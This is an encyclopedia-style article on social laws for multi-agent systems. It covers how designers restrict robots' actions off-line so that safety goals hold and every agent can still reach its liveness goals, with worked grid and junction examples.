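# Social laws for multi-agent systems: restricting actions so that safety is guaranteed and every agent can still reach its goals

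## Agents that share an environment, and the idea of a social law

In multi-agent systems, a field of artificial intelligence, a social law is a set of rules that forbids each agent from taking certain actions in certain states. A designer fixes these rules before any agent acts. An agent here is any program or robot that has a state and repeatedly chooses an action. Examples include a delivery robot in a corridor and a process on a computer network. The designer tries to forbid enough actions to keep the agents out of each other's way while still letting each agent reach its goals. Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and David Fitoussi developed the idea between 1990 and 2000, and researchers were still extending it in 2026.

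When several agents share an environment, one can accidentally interfere with another's goals while pursuing its own. Moses and Tennenholtz begin *Artificial Social Systems* with a warehouse in which fifty robots fetch and store products for tens of customers at a time. Each robot may have a good route to its shelf, but the routes cross. The same problem arises among people. Each branch of a trucking company schedules its own drivers, which changes what the whole company can deliver next week. A programmer on a large software project writes code whose behaviour depends on code that colleagues are still writing.

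*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes the Gofer project, a plan at Stanford University around 1990 to populate a future building with about 100 mobile robots. Members of the department would program them individually, much as they used their workstations. *Indoor Automation with Many Mobile Robots*, by the project's own team (Caloud, Choi and colleagues, 1992), puts the planned number at several dozen, and the survey *Cooperative Mobile Robotics* (Cao, Fukunaga and colleagues) reports trials with three physical robots. Even as a plan, the project raised a real problem, because no one person would write all the programs and nobody could know what errands other owners would give their robots.

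Shoham and Tennenholtz consider two extreme ways to handle conflicts between robots and reject both as general solutions. In the first, a single programmer writes the programs for all the robots and treats a clash between two robots like a clash between two actions of one robot. But nobody has that authority in a building full of individually programmed robots. The programmer would also have to revise every program whenever a robot joined or left, and would still need a method for preventing clashes. In the second, everyone programs freely and the robots resolve each conflict as it arises, by appealing to a central traffic controller or negotiating with one another. Without constraints set in advance, though, there may be so many conflicts that requests swamp the controller or the robots have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz would keep controllers and negotiation but want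 to make both less necessary.

### Keep to the right

Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of robots that travel along marked paths, as cars do along streets, and whose programmers all accept the rule of keeping to the right. Two robots that meet head-on then pass each other without instructions from a controller or any exchange of messages. The rule forbids plans that take a robot down the left side, even where that is shorter. But each programmer can rely on every other robot to keep right, and so can plan a route without knowing which other robots are on the paths or where they are going.

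Tennenholtz (1998) distinguishes a convention, which fixes one particular joint action for the agents to follow, from social laws in general, which may allow several joint actions and prohibit others. He gives keeping to the right of the road as an example of a convention, but whether it is one depends on how many of a robot's choices the designer considers. The rule leaves a robot only one strategy if all it chooses is the side of the path, but many if it also chooses its route, speed and stops.

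Laws can also cover matters other than traffic. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention duties to return shared tools to their places and to notify other robots of where a certain tool is. These duties fit the definition of a law as a set of prohibitions, because a designer can require an action in some state by prohibiting all the others there, including doing nothing. Moses and Tennenholtz give the example of an agent that must put out a fire.

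### Two robots on four squares

Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A blue robot starts in the north-west square of a two-by-two grid, and a red robot starts in the south-east square. Each robot has to reach the other's starting square. At each step, both move at the same time, either north, south, east or west. If they land on the same square, they collide and neither can act again.

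A robot's *state* is its own current situation, which here is just the square it occupies. The *configuration* is the list of both robots' states. At the start, the blue robot is in the north-west and the red robot is in the south-east. An *action* is one move by one robot, and a *joint action* is the list of moves that both robots make at once. We need both terms because where a robot ends up depends on the other robot's move as well as its own. When the blue robot moves east, it reaches the north-east square safely if the red robot moves west, but the two collide if the red robot moves north.

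A *plan* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Unlike a route, it also covers squares the robot may never visit. Leaving aside moves that would run off the grid, a robot has two actions in each of four squares, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 plans. A plan *guarantees* a goal if it reaches that goal whatever the other agents do, as long as they follow the rules that bind them. This standard is demanding, because the blue robot's plan fails it if even one of the red robot's allowed plans would lead to a collision.

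Without any rules, the blue robot has no plan that guarantees it will reach its goal. Its first move must be east or south. If it moves east, the red robot may move north, and they collide in the north-east square. If it moves south, the red robot may move west, and they collide in the south-west square. Fernandez and colleagues award one point for arriving, so the most either robot can be sure of is zero. Moses and Tennenholtz describe the same problem at an intersection, where no agent has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing as long as a waiting agent may move in at any moment.

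Suppose a social law now allows robots to move only clockwise, which prohibits one of the two moves in each square. A *lawful plan* (called a "legal plan" in the original papers) is a plan that never picks a prohibited action. Once a law is in force, a guarantee has to hold only against the lawful plans of the other agents. The blue robot goes east and then south, the red robot goes west and then north, and both arrive after two steps. An anticlockwise law would work equally well. But if one robot had a clockwise rule and the other an anticlockwise rule, they would collide on the first step, so the choice between two laws can matter less than whether the rules for all the agents are compatible.

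The designer chose this law *off-line*, before the agents started to act. Whatever the agents compute and do while running is *on-line*. Moses and Tennenholtz give practical reasons for designing laws mainly off-line. A designer usually has far more time and computing power than a running robot, and can attempt problems that would be too hard for the robot. The agents also never have to resolve a conflict that the law prevents. And the designer can change the environment together with the law, by adding a traffic light or altering a road, which is much harder once the agents are running. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that a designer needs to find the law only once, as long as the system stays the same, whereas agents plan all the time. They concede that off-line design is sometimes infeasible, because the designer does not know in advance what the agents will be like, or because the agents change.

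### From the empty law to the law that dictates every move

The clockwise law leaves each robot one plan out of sixteen. On so small a grid, where the robots have to keep moving, no law can leave them much more choice. The robots start on opposite corners, so both have the same two neighbouring squares. A law can prevent a collision only by assigning one of these squares to each robot, and after the step the robots are on opposite corners again.

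A law like this has the same effect as a single programmer, since it dictates every move. Shoham and Tennenholtz accordingly treat the single programmer as one limiting case of a social law and unconstrained programming as the other, the "vacuous law", which prohibits nothing. Any law that forbids something but still leaves the agents something to decide lies on a scale between these extremes. An example is keeping to the right, for a robot that still plans its own route. The scale is slightly too simple, because the clockwise and anticlockwise laws are equally strict and neither is a relaxed version of the other.

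Moses and Tennenholtz call choosing a point between the extremes the *golden mean problem*, and they consider it the central problem in designing what they call artificial social systems. It is hard because a prohibition can put some of an agent's goals out of reach, but by restricting the other agents it can also let that agent guarantee goals that no plan could guarantee before, use shorter plans, or compute its plans more easily. Under a law that is too loose, each agent has many plans to choose from, but few still work once the others have made their own choices. A law that is too strict prevents collisions but also rules out actions the agents need. For example, Shoham and Tennenholtz note that forbidding all motion would prevent every collision but also keep every robot from its destination. Fernandez and colleagues give a less extreme example, a speed limit of ten miles an hour for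 autonomous vehicles, under which the vehicles would seldom interfere with one another but each would gain little from its trips.

What counts as a good balance depends on the application, and Moses and Tennenholtz expect that a given system will usually have many acceptable laws. They also point out that a law can determine which goals are attainable. For example, a rule that passengers wait in line for a bus removes the goal of boarding ahead of everyone else and gives weaker or more polite passengers fair service. A designer who writes such a rule favors one group over the other, possibly without noticing. The golden mean problem is therefore well defined only once someone has specified what must never happen and what each agent must be able to reach.

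### Where the idea comes from

Traffic rules for robots were not unique to this line of work. Cao and colleagues describe robots of the period that followed rules such as keeping right, stopping at intersections and leaving enough space behind the robot in front. They cite the Gofer project for robots confined to prescribed roads, with rules much like human traffic laws. Moses and Tennenholtz first proposed studying such restrictions explicitly and formally, as a distinct component of design, in a 1990 technical report of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, on which *Artificial Social Systems* draws. In *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model*, Tennenholtz and Moses (1989) had already described agents in terms of configurations and joint actions, but there they studied whether the agents could together achieve all of their individual goals.

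The next work came from Stanford. In *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) studied how to derive laws automatically, and their 1995 article covers both that question and traffic laws for robots on a grid. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, asked how to choose among several laws that all work. Their *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (2000) broadens this study and includes an example of robots on a ring of stations. Requiring the robots to move clockwise constantly prevents collisions but leaves them no choice, and a less restrictive law is just as safe.

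The concept of a social law is better dated to 1990. Fernandez and colleagues credit it to Shoham and Tennenholtz, but Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote that the image was "not original to us" and that Moses and Tennenholtz had made it explicit.

### The assumption of obedience

Every guarantee in this early work depends on all agents obeying the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz promise freedom from collisions "provided that all programmers abide by the law", and Moses and Tennenholtz assume that agents conform to whatever the designer prescribes. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a paper from a related line of research, explains that agents might be expected to obey because their designers have full control over them and build them to follow the laws, whether or not they benefit individually.

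Assuming that every agent obeys the law is plausible for a warehouse with one owner. It is less plausible for the building at Stanford, where laws were proposed because nobody controls all the programs, yet the guarantee requires every programmer to comply. Shoham and Tennenholtz listed obedience among the harder assumptions to relax, and asked how vulnerable a society of agents would be to rogue members. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field ever since their work, and Fernandez and colleagues still make it. On the four-square grid that Fernandez and colleagues use, one unlawful move is enough to break the guarantee. If the red robot first moves north, it meets the blue robot in the north-east square, because the blue robot has moved east as the law requires.

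## How a social law enters the description of an action

On the two-by-two grid, the blue robot can move east safely only if the red robot is not allowed to move north. If the description of the eastward move mentions only the blue robot's square, it omits information that the blue robot's programmer needs. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore include the law in the description of every action.

### Describing an action when others act too

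In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, all agents repeatedly act at the same time, and each action takes an agent from one state to the next. A *transition function* gives the next state. For an agent alone, this function needs only the agent's state and action. When there are other agents, a designer could write it in two obvious ways, but Shoham and Tennenholtz find both too extreme.

One way to describe the effects of actions is with a table for the whole system, with a row for every combination of configuration and joint action. Its predictions are exact, but finding out what happens when a car turns left at a junction requires the states and actions of all the other cars. The table also grows quickly with the number of cars. If each of ten cars has 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 combinations per car and 100^10, or 10^20, rows.

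The other way is to give each agent its own transition function and treat the result of each action as uncertain. A left turn then leads either to a new position or to a collision. The driver needs no information about the other agents, but a plan that includes a left turn can't guarantee a safe arrival.

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that the driver knows which actions the law forbids the others to take, but not which actions they will choose. Their transition function therefore takes the law as a third input. T(s, a, law) is the set of states that could follow when an agent in state *s* takes action *a* while that law is in force. This prediction is usually less exact than the full table's but more exact than one made with no information about the others.

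To work out T from the full table, a designer fixes one agent's state and action, goes through all the states the others could be in and all the lawful actions they could take, and collects the states the first agent could end up in. For the blue robot moving east from the north-west square, this set is "north-east or collided" without a law. Under the clockwise law it is just "north-east", because a robot can lawfully enter that square only from the north-west, where the blue robot is.

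### Constraints and the two conditions on T

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a *constraint* as a pair (a, φ), where *a* is an action and φ is a sentence describing the states in which the law prohibits it. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. This limit costs nothing, because a designer can join two conditions for the same action with "or". The clockwise law consists of four constraints:

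- (east, "in the south-west square")
- (south, "in the north-west square")
- (west, "in the north-east square")
- (north, "in the south-east square")

The function T must meet two conditions. First, a prohibited action has no successor states, so if the law contains (a, φ) and φ is true in state *s*, then T(s, a, law) is the empty set. Second, if one law prohibits each action wherever another does, and possibly elsewhere too, the set of possible results under the first law must lie within the set under the second. This is because a stricter law leaves the other agents fewer actions, which can remove possible results but cannot add any.

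In one example, cars arrive at a junction one at a time, and the car that has waited longest goes first. Each constraint covers a single action, so this priority rule needs three constraints, one each for turning left, turning right and going straight on. All three have the condition "a car that arrived earlier is still at the junction". The table compares this law with having no law and with a ban on entering the junction.

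| Law in force | Left turn by the car that arrived first | Left turn by a car that arrived later |
|---|---|---|
| None | turned or collided | turned or collided |
| First come, first served | turned | no successor states |
| Nobody may enter | no successor states | no successor states |

Each law is stricter than the one above it, and each set lies within the set above it. The priority rule takes the left turn away from the later car and removes the collision from the first car's turn. If a designer only deleted the prohibited actions from each car's list and left the descriptions of the other actions alone, the later car would lose its turn, but the outcome of the first car's turn would still be "turned or collided". The model would include the law's restriction without the safety it provides. This is why Shoham and Tennenholtz want the law inside the description of actions. They contrast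 their model with supervisory control, a branch of control theory in which restricting some actions does not change the effects of the others.

The empty set means that the model does not predict what happens after an unlawful turn, so a designer cannot use that entry to work out the damage such a turn would cause. The later car may still be physically able to turn.

Designers will rarely fill in T for every possible law, so Shoham and Tennenholtz add a default. If a law has no entry, its possible results are the states that appear in every looser law's entry. Suppose a rule for oncoming cars leaves "turned or hit from the side", and a rule for cars from the side road leaves "turned or hit head-on". With both rules in force, only "turned" remains. If there are no entries for looser laws either, the default is the empty set, so a forgotten entry can't be distinguished from a prohibition.

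A set of possible results contains less information than the full table. It has no probabilities, for example, so "turned or collided" describes both a junction where half of all turns end in a crash and a junction where one in a million does. Fernandez and colleagues include probabilities by applying the law to a *stochastic game*, a model in which the current situation and the joint action determine how likely each next situation is. The law turns one such game into another that represents the same environment with restricted agents. But the function that gives the probabilities again requires every agent's action as input.

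T can also omit information about what happens over several steps. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and the law requires a robot that blocks the other to move on after one step. If the robot behind waits, the result is "blocked or clear", since the one in front may have just arrived or may be about to leave. The next wait has the same two possible results, so according to T the robot might wait forever, although the law rules this out. The designer can fix this by including the time already spent waiting in the robot's state. When T is worked out in this way, a plan that guarantees a goal according to T also guarantees it according to the full table, but a plan that guarantees a goal according to the full table may not do so according to T.

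### Listing what is allowed

Moses and Tennenholtz describe a law by what it permits. For each agent and each situation of the whole system, a function called Able gives the actions physically possible for the agent, and a function called Legal picks out those that the law allows. The law leaves the full table unchanged but limits which joint actions can occur. An agent that goes through the lawful actions of all the others to see where its own action may lead finds fewer possible results, which is the same benefit it gets from T. Legal has to meet three conditions.

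Moses and Tennenholtz call the condition on knowledge *epistemological adequacy*. If an agent cannot tell two situations apart, the law must allow it the same actions in both, so that the agent always knows what it may do. The laws a designer can choose therefore depend on what the agents can sense. Shoham and Tennenholtz make the same point with a law against leaving garbage in public places, which assumes that agents can recognise garbage and public places. The priority rule at the junction likewise assumes that a driver can tell which cars arrived earlier. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz point out that an agent might still break a law suited to its sensors if those sensors fail.

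*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) offers another way to treat a law that depends on something an agent cannot sense. It studies a logic for granting actions to agents, or removing them, wherever some condition holds. It also assumes that agents know which actions they have, but in its logic a change of actions can give an agent new knowledge. In the paper's example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient, and one of them cannot distinguish the patient's room from the salon. If this robot receives the action "right" everywhere except in the patient's room, it can tell the two rooms apart by whether it has that action. Removing an action has the same effect. In a real building, somebody or something would have to supply the information, as a traffic light does for drivers who cannot see the cross traffic at a junction.

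*Physical adequacy* requires every allowed action to be possible, so a law cannot satisfy the definition by allowing a robot without an arm only to pick up a tool. *Non-triviality* requires the law to allow at least one action in every situation. Agents in these models must act at every step, so without this condition an agent could face a situation where every action was unlawful.

Shoham and Tennenholtz do not include non-triviality in their definition of a law, but their requirement that a lawful plan pick an action in every state has much the same effect. If a law prohibits every action in even one state, no lawful plan exists and the law is useless. Galimullin and colleagues instead let an agent keep all its actions in any state where a removal would leave it with none. This keeps the model running but can surprise a designer, because if an agent has two actions, removing both at once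 has no effect, even though either could be removed alone. Galimullin and colleagues mention the alternative of removing only some of the actions, which would require a ranking to decide which ones to remove.

The two versions of a law also differ in which states they can distinguish. A constraint uses a sentence, so it cannot treat two states differently if the same sentences are true in both, but Legal can because it assigns a set of actions to each situation directly. Galimullin and colleagues show that this difference is easy to remove in a finite model by giving each state a label that is true nowhere else. Conditions written as sentences can then reproduce any list of prohibited actions and states. But a law written this way is as long as the list, whereas a sentence such as "the light is red" can cover thousands of states.

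### Turning a prohibition into a duty

The duty to put out a fire can be written as a set of constraints, each prohibiting one of the agent's other actions, such as waiting or moving, under the condition "there is a fire here". Moses and Tennenholtz call an action *socially necessary* for an agent when it is the only action in Legal. Prohibiting only waiting would create a weaker duty, under which the agent must do something but can choose what. Both duties require the model to count doing nothing as an action, because a law can prohibit only actions on the agent's list.

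Moses and Tennenholtz use a door to explain when a designer needs such a duty. Alice has to get to the other side to achieve a goal that the law is supposed to keep within her reach, and she can do so only if Bob opens the door. The law must require Bob to open it, because if it only permitted him to, he might lawfully do something else.

Under the condition on knowledge, Bob must be able to tell when he has this duty. Moses and Tennenholtz prove more generally that if an agent believes that it must take an action when some fact holds and may not take it otherwise, the agent must believe either that the fact holds or that it does not. If Bob believes that Alice cannot reach a certain goal unless he opens the door, and the law does not require him to open it, he can also conclude that she is not currently pursuing that goal.

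Some duties concern an outcome that takes many steps to reach, and spelling them out action by action would be tedious. Moses and Tennenholtz give the example of a rule that a group must help an agent whose house is on fire. A system enforces this rule if, whenever the house is on fire and the agent and the group have a joint lawful plan that is sure to put the fire out, the agent also has a lawful plan of its own that is sure to do so as long as everyone else obeys the law. The agent does not have to ask for help or arrange it, because the law obliges the others to help.

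### Identical agents, one law and simultaneous steps

Shoham and Tennenholtz give all their agents the same states, actions and transition function. They compare this to giving the agents the same hardware. The agents may still be in different states, or act differently in the same state. They also apply the same constraints to every agent. They made both assumptions for convenience and consider neither crucial to their results, but both limit what a designer can express.

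A shared list of actions suits a fleet of robots of the same model. In a warehouse with forklifts and sweepers, the designer could include each robot's type in its state and prohibit sweepers from lifting. But Shoham and Tennenholtz require a good law to let an agent get from any state on a given list to any other state on it, and a sweeper cannot reach a state in which it is a forklift. The designer would need a separate list of states for each type, which their definition does not provide.

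When all agents share one law, a designer cannot settle a conflict by naming the agent that must give way. Suppose two cars reach the junction at the same moment, and the law's conditions are true of both or of neither. The law then either allows both to enter, and they may collide, or makes both wait, and they face the same situation at the next step. The designer has to find some difference between their states, such as which road each car is on. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, like Moses and Tennenholtz, give each agent its own states and restrictions, so a law can require agent 1 to wait for agent 2. However, the designer then has to write restrictions for every new agent, while a common law already covers any new robot with the same hardware.

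Simultaneous steps require a common clock and actions that all take equally long. On the four-square grid, the clockwise law is safe only if the robots' steps are simultaneous. If the red robot's motor stalls for two steps, the blue robot moves east and then south, as the law requires, and hits the red robot in the south-east square, although neither robot has made a prohibited move. A law for robots that may stall would at least have to prohibit entering an occupied square. The robots would then need sensors to detect one another and permission to stand still, neither of which they need under the clockwise law. Fernandez and colleagues keep the simultaneous steps but cite 2019 work by Nir and Karpas that extends social laws to robots acting in continuous time.

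## Safety goals and liveness goals

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz use *safety goals* to specify what must never happen and *liveness goals* to specify what each agent must be able to reach.

A safety goal is a set of acceptable configurations. The system meets the goal if no combination of lawful plans leads to a configuration outside the set. Suppose two robots travel between ten stations on a ring and collide if they are at the same station. There are 10 × 10 = 100 configurations. In ten of them the robots share a station, and the safety goal consists of the other 90.

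A liveness goal is a set of one agent's own states. A plan guarantees the goal if the agent reaches at least one of these states within a limited number of steps, whatever lawful plans the other agents follow. The limit must be polynomial in the size of the system, which Fitoussi and Tennenholtz measure as the number of actions plus the largest number of states any agent has. A designer who wants each robot on the ring to be able to visit every station gives each robot ten liveness goals.

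Each of these goals contains many states because Fitoussi and Tennenholtz put a time-stamp on every state. "Station 3 at step 4" and "station 3 at step 5" are different states, and the goal of reaching station 3 includes both. The designer can set a deadline by leaving the later states out of the goal. Passing through one of the goal's states is enough to achieve it, so a robot that has to stay and unload needs a goal such as "at station 3 and unloaded".

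The polynomial limit is meant to exclude plans that succeed too late to be useful. If all robots keep moving clockwise around *n* stations, each robot reaches any other station in at most *n* − 1 steps. A plan that needed 2^n steps would take more than 10^15 steps on a ring of 50 stations, or about 36 million years at one step per second. The limit is only meaningful for a family of systems of increasing size, because any single number of steps is below some polynomial. In Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's model, the limit holds automatically. Time-stamps prevent a run from returning to an earlier state, so a run can't have more steps than the agent has states. The effective limit on plans in this model is a separate assumption that some finite number of steps is enough to reach any goal.

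### One plan or every plan

For two agents, the conditions are:

- A safety goal holds if, for every lawful plan of agent 1 and every lawful plan of agent 2, the system stays in the acceptable configurations.
- A liveness goal of agent 1 holds if agent 1 has at least one lawful plan that reaches the goal against every lawful plan of agent 2.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also give a more abstract definition, in which a goal is the set of all pairs of plans that achieve it. The same set can then serve as either kind of goal. For example, if the set contains all the pairs of plans under which robot 1 visits station 3, using it as a safety goal makes the visit compulsory, while using it as a liveness goal only requires that robot 1 can guarantee the visit.

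A law can meet every liveness goal and still fail a safety goal. In an example from Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, two agents each have two plans, *a* and *b*, with these results:

| | Agent 2 follows *a* | Agent 2 follows *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 follows *a* | both reach their goals | both reach their goals |
| Agent 1 follows *b* | forbidden state | both reach their goals |

Even without a law, agent 1 can guarantee its goal with *a*, and agent 2 can guarantee its own with *b*. But they don't have to choose these plans, and if agent 1 follows *b* while agent 2 follows *a*, they end up in the forbidden state. A designer checking a safety goal therefore has to consider plans that a sensible agent would avoid.

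The liveness condition also requires the agent to choose its plan without knowing what the others will do. On the four-square grid with no law, going south and then east works for the blue robot if the red robot starts north, and going east and then south works if the red robot starts west, but no single plan works against both routes.

### Safety and liveness in program verification

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from program verification, the study of how to prove programs correct. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used them for programs that run several processes at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In a later note on the paper, Lamport wrote that he took the terms from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent processes.

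In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below 0 or rises above *b*. This holds even in a run where only the producer gets a turn. In that run, the buffer fills up, the producer keeps checking it forever, and the consumer never takes a message. A proof of liveness has to exclude such runs. The social-law model already excludes them because every agent acts at every step.

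*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety and liveness precisely. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A program has a property if all its runs are in the set. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation. With a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a program stop with the right answer combines never stopping with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually stopping (liveness).

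Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's safety goals are safety properties in this sense, since nothing can undo a visit to an unacceptable configuration. But they can express fewer properties, because a safety goal only specifies which individual configurations are acceptable. For example, Alpern and Schneider count "first come, first served" as a safety property, but a set of configurations can express it only if the agents' states record who came first.

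Liveness goals differ more from the older notion. Lamport's liveness properties require something to happen in every run, whereas a liveness goal requires only that the agent be able to achieve something. A robot can therefore have ten liveness goals and pursue only one of them. If a robot never visits station 3, the run violates the property "the robot eventually visits station 3", but it doesn't violate the liveness goal as long as the robot had a plan that would have taken it there. An observer couldn't tell from the run alone whether such a plan existed, because that depends on what the robot could have done and how the other agents could lawfully have acted.

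The limit on the number of steps is another difference. Suppose a robot has to reach station 3 within nine steps. If it hasn't arrived by then, no continuation can meet the requirement, so the requirement is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness property. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) describes the same shift in real-time systems, where a response within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety". Once an agent has chosen a plan that guarantees it will reach a liveness goal by a known step, reaching the goal by that step is a safety property of the runs that follow.

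A designer can also write a positive requirement as a safety goal by giving it a deadline. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz do this for processes on a network that must all hold the same value, 0 or 1, at a given time *T*. Any configuration is acceptable before *T*, but at *T* the values must match. No process may opt out, so the requirement has to hold under all lawful behaviour.

### Socially acceptable worlds and goals

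Moses and Tennenholtz had earlier divided a designer's requirements in a similar way. They start with a set of *socially acceptable worlds*, where a world is a situation of the whole system. The system must never leave this set as long as all agents obey the law. They add a set of *socially acceptable goals*, which an agent should always be able to attain. Each goal is the set of worlds in which the agent has achieved it.

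The word "always" makes this requirement stricter in one respect than Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's, under which an agent needs a plan that works from the start. Suppose a warehouse robot may lawfully drive down a ramp but has no lawful way back up. The robot can still guarantee reaching a shelf on the upper floor by following a plan that avoids the ramp, and this satisfies Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's requirement. Moses and Tennenholtz require a plan from every world that lawful behaviour can lead to, so the law fails if the robot might be sent to that shelf while it is downstairs. This stricter requirement suits systems like theirs, in which owners can give agents new goals while the system is running.

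Moses and Tennenholtz compare the acceptable worlds to safety and fairness in program specification, and the acceptable goals "very roughly" to liveness. They also remark that a designer could technically use either set alone, because they place no limits on what a world can record. For example, a designer could replace acceptable worlds with a goal by adding a bystander that can only do nothing and giving it the goal of reaching step 1,000 with no accident on record. The bystander has one plan, which guarantees the goal only if the other agents cannot lawfully cause an accident by then.

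Replacing goals with acceptable worlds is more awkward. The description of each world could include how long an agent has been pursuing its current goal, and the designer could reject worlds in which that time is too long. But the law would then have to make the agent reach its goal, whereas the original requirement was only that the agent be able to reach it. Moses and Tennenholtz keep both the set of goals and the set of acceptable worlds because they see them as specifying different aspects of a system, and they expect designers to revise both with experience.

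### Goals that a law should not protect

Some goals should not be on the list. Moses and Tennenholtz call a goal "anti-social" if letting an agent attain it may cause unreasonable damage to others. Their most blatant example is hurting another agent. They also suggest that a law might stop an agent from eating a whole birthday cake while ensuring that anyone who wants a piece can have one.

No law can guarantee that two agents will both reach their goals if those goals exclude each other. Suppose two agents each want the whole cake, and each has a lawful plan that guarantees it. If both followed their plans, each would end up with the whole cake, which is impossible.

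This argument does not rule out the goal of damaging another robot if the damage would not keep that robot from any of its goals. The designer has to leave such a goal off the list deliberately. Leaving it off doesn't prohibit the damage, since a law may permit more than its designer set out to protect. To prevent the damage, the designer also needs a safety goal that excludes every configuration with a damaged robot.

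### Two cars at a junction

*Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) describes a traffic law that is safe but too restrictive. The law allows a car to enter a junction only if the crossing road is free. The safety goal is that cars from crossing roads are never in the junction together, and each car's liveness goal is to get across.

Two cars that arrive at the same moment on crossing roads will never collide, but each finds the other road occupied at every step, so neither has a lawful plan for crossing. Karpas and colleagues find a similar deadlock under the rule that a driver waits until there are no cars to the right. If three cars are at a four-way junction, one of them has no car to its right and can go. Four cars would all wait forever, and a designer who tested the rule with only two or three would miss this deadlock.

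Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, but a designer can't easily turn it into a safety goal. The configuration "two cars are waiting on crossing roads" can arise briefly under a good law, so excluding it would be too strict. To distinguish a deadlock from a brief wait, the cars' states would have to record how long each has waited. Checking the liveness goals reveals the deadlock without this extra information.

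Karpas and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving one road the right of way. With two cars, this works only if the law also requires the car with priority to drive on. Otherwise that car could legally stand still forever, and the other would have no guarantee of getting across. With more cars, steady traffic on the main road could also keep a car on the side road waiting indefinitely.

Taking turns avoids both problems. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) describes a cyclic traffic light that sorts the possible moves through the junction into *K* groups, so that moves in the same group never conflict. At step *t*, cars may make only the moves in group *t* mod *K*. With two crossing roads and *K* = 2, cars from one road may enter at even steps and cars from the other at odd steps. Crossing takes one step in this model, so a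 car at the front of its queue waits at most one step for its turn, even if the cars on the other road don't use theirs. A car further back can't move until the one in front does, so the law must also prohibit cars from standing still when their turn comes.

The drawback is that a car may have to wait at an empty junction. Alpturer and colleagues consider cars that share a clock but send no messages and cannot sense the other road. They conclude that no correct protocol can avoid this waiting, because a car cannot know that it could safely go.

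Alpturer and colleagues use liveness in the older sense, that every car eventually goes through. They require a traffic light to allow each move again and again, but they set no limit on the time between turns. A light that lets the side road go only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would meet this condition. But a car arriving just after step 1,024 would wait until step 2,048, and the longest waits would keep growing. Because no fixed number of steps covers every wait, this light could not give the kind of guarantee Fitoussi and Tennenholtz require, whereas strictly alternating turns could.

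A good rule for one junction may not be enough for a network of streets. If cars fill a loop of streets, each may be waiting for space that the car ahead occupies. *Rules of the Road* (2020) gives priority in a conflict to the car that has waited longest, but its proof of liveness assumes traffic too sparse to fill even the smallest loop.

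## What makes a law useful

Researchers call a law *useful* if it passes their tests for safety and for the agents' goals, but those tests differ. Shoham and Tennenholtz test only whether agents can get where they need to go. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz test both this and safety. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, test only safety. In one version of their model, Moses and Tennenholtz give each outcome a payoff and test whether every agent can be sure of a large enough one. Tennenholtz (1998) does the same in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*.

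| Definition | What the law must ensure | Can lawful agents still collide? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Tennenholtz | Every agent has a lawful plan that is sure to take it from any state on a list to any other state on the list | Yes, if they choose careless plans |
| Fitoussi and Tennenholtz | Every safety goal holds under all lawful plans, and every agent has a lawful plan that guarantees each of its liveness goals | No, if a safety goal excludes collisions |
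| Moses and Tennenholtz (payoff version), Tennenholtz | Every agent has a permitted strategy worth at least a fixed amount, whatever permitted strategies the others choose | Yes, if they choose careless strategies |
| Shi and Naumov | No combination of lawful actions produces a prohibited outcome | No, if the designer lists collisions as prohibited |

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's definition is the most complete of these, and "useful" without an author's name means useful in their sense.

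### Plans between focal states

Shoham and Tennenholtz have the designer choose some of the agents' states as *focal states*. In a building with delivery robots, these could be the states of standing at each office door. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has, for each other focal state, a lawful plan that reaches it in every *execution*, meaning every sequence of states that may result when the agent follows the plan while the law is in force. With five offices, there are 5 × 4 = 20 journeys, but it is enough to check five that form a loop, because a robot can reach any office by continuing around the loop.

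The plan can include different routes for different situations. If a robot finds the corridor blocked, it can wait or take another, as long as it reaches the right door in every case. As with a liveness goal, it only has to pass through the destination.

This definition suits errands better than jobs that an agent does once. If the designer lists both "wall unpainted" and "wall painted" as focal states, a useful law must also let the robot get from the painted wall back to the unpainted one. Shoham and Tennenholtz avoid this problem in the artificial systems they construct for a proof about computing laws by including an action that takes an agent from any state back to the first. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz don't need such an action because they specify starting states separately from goals.

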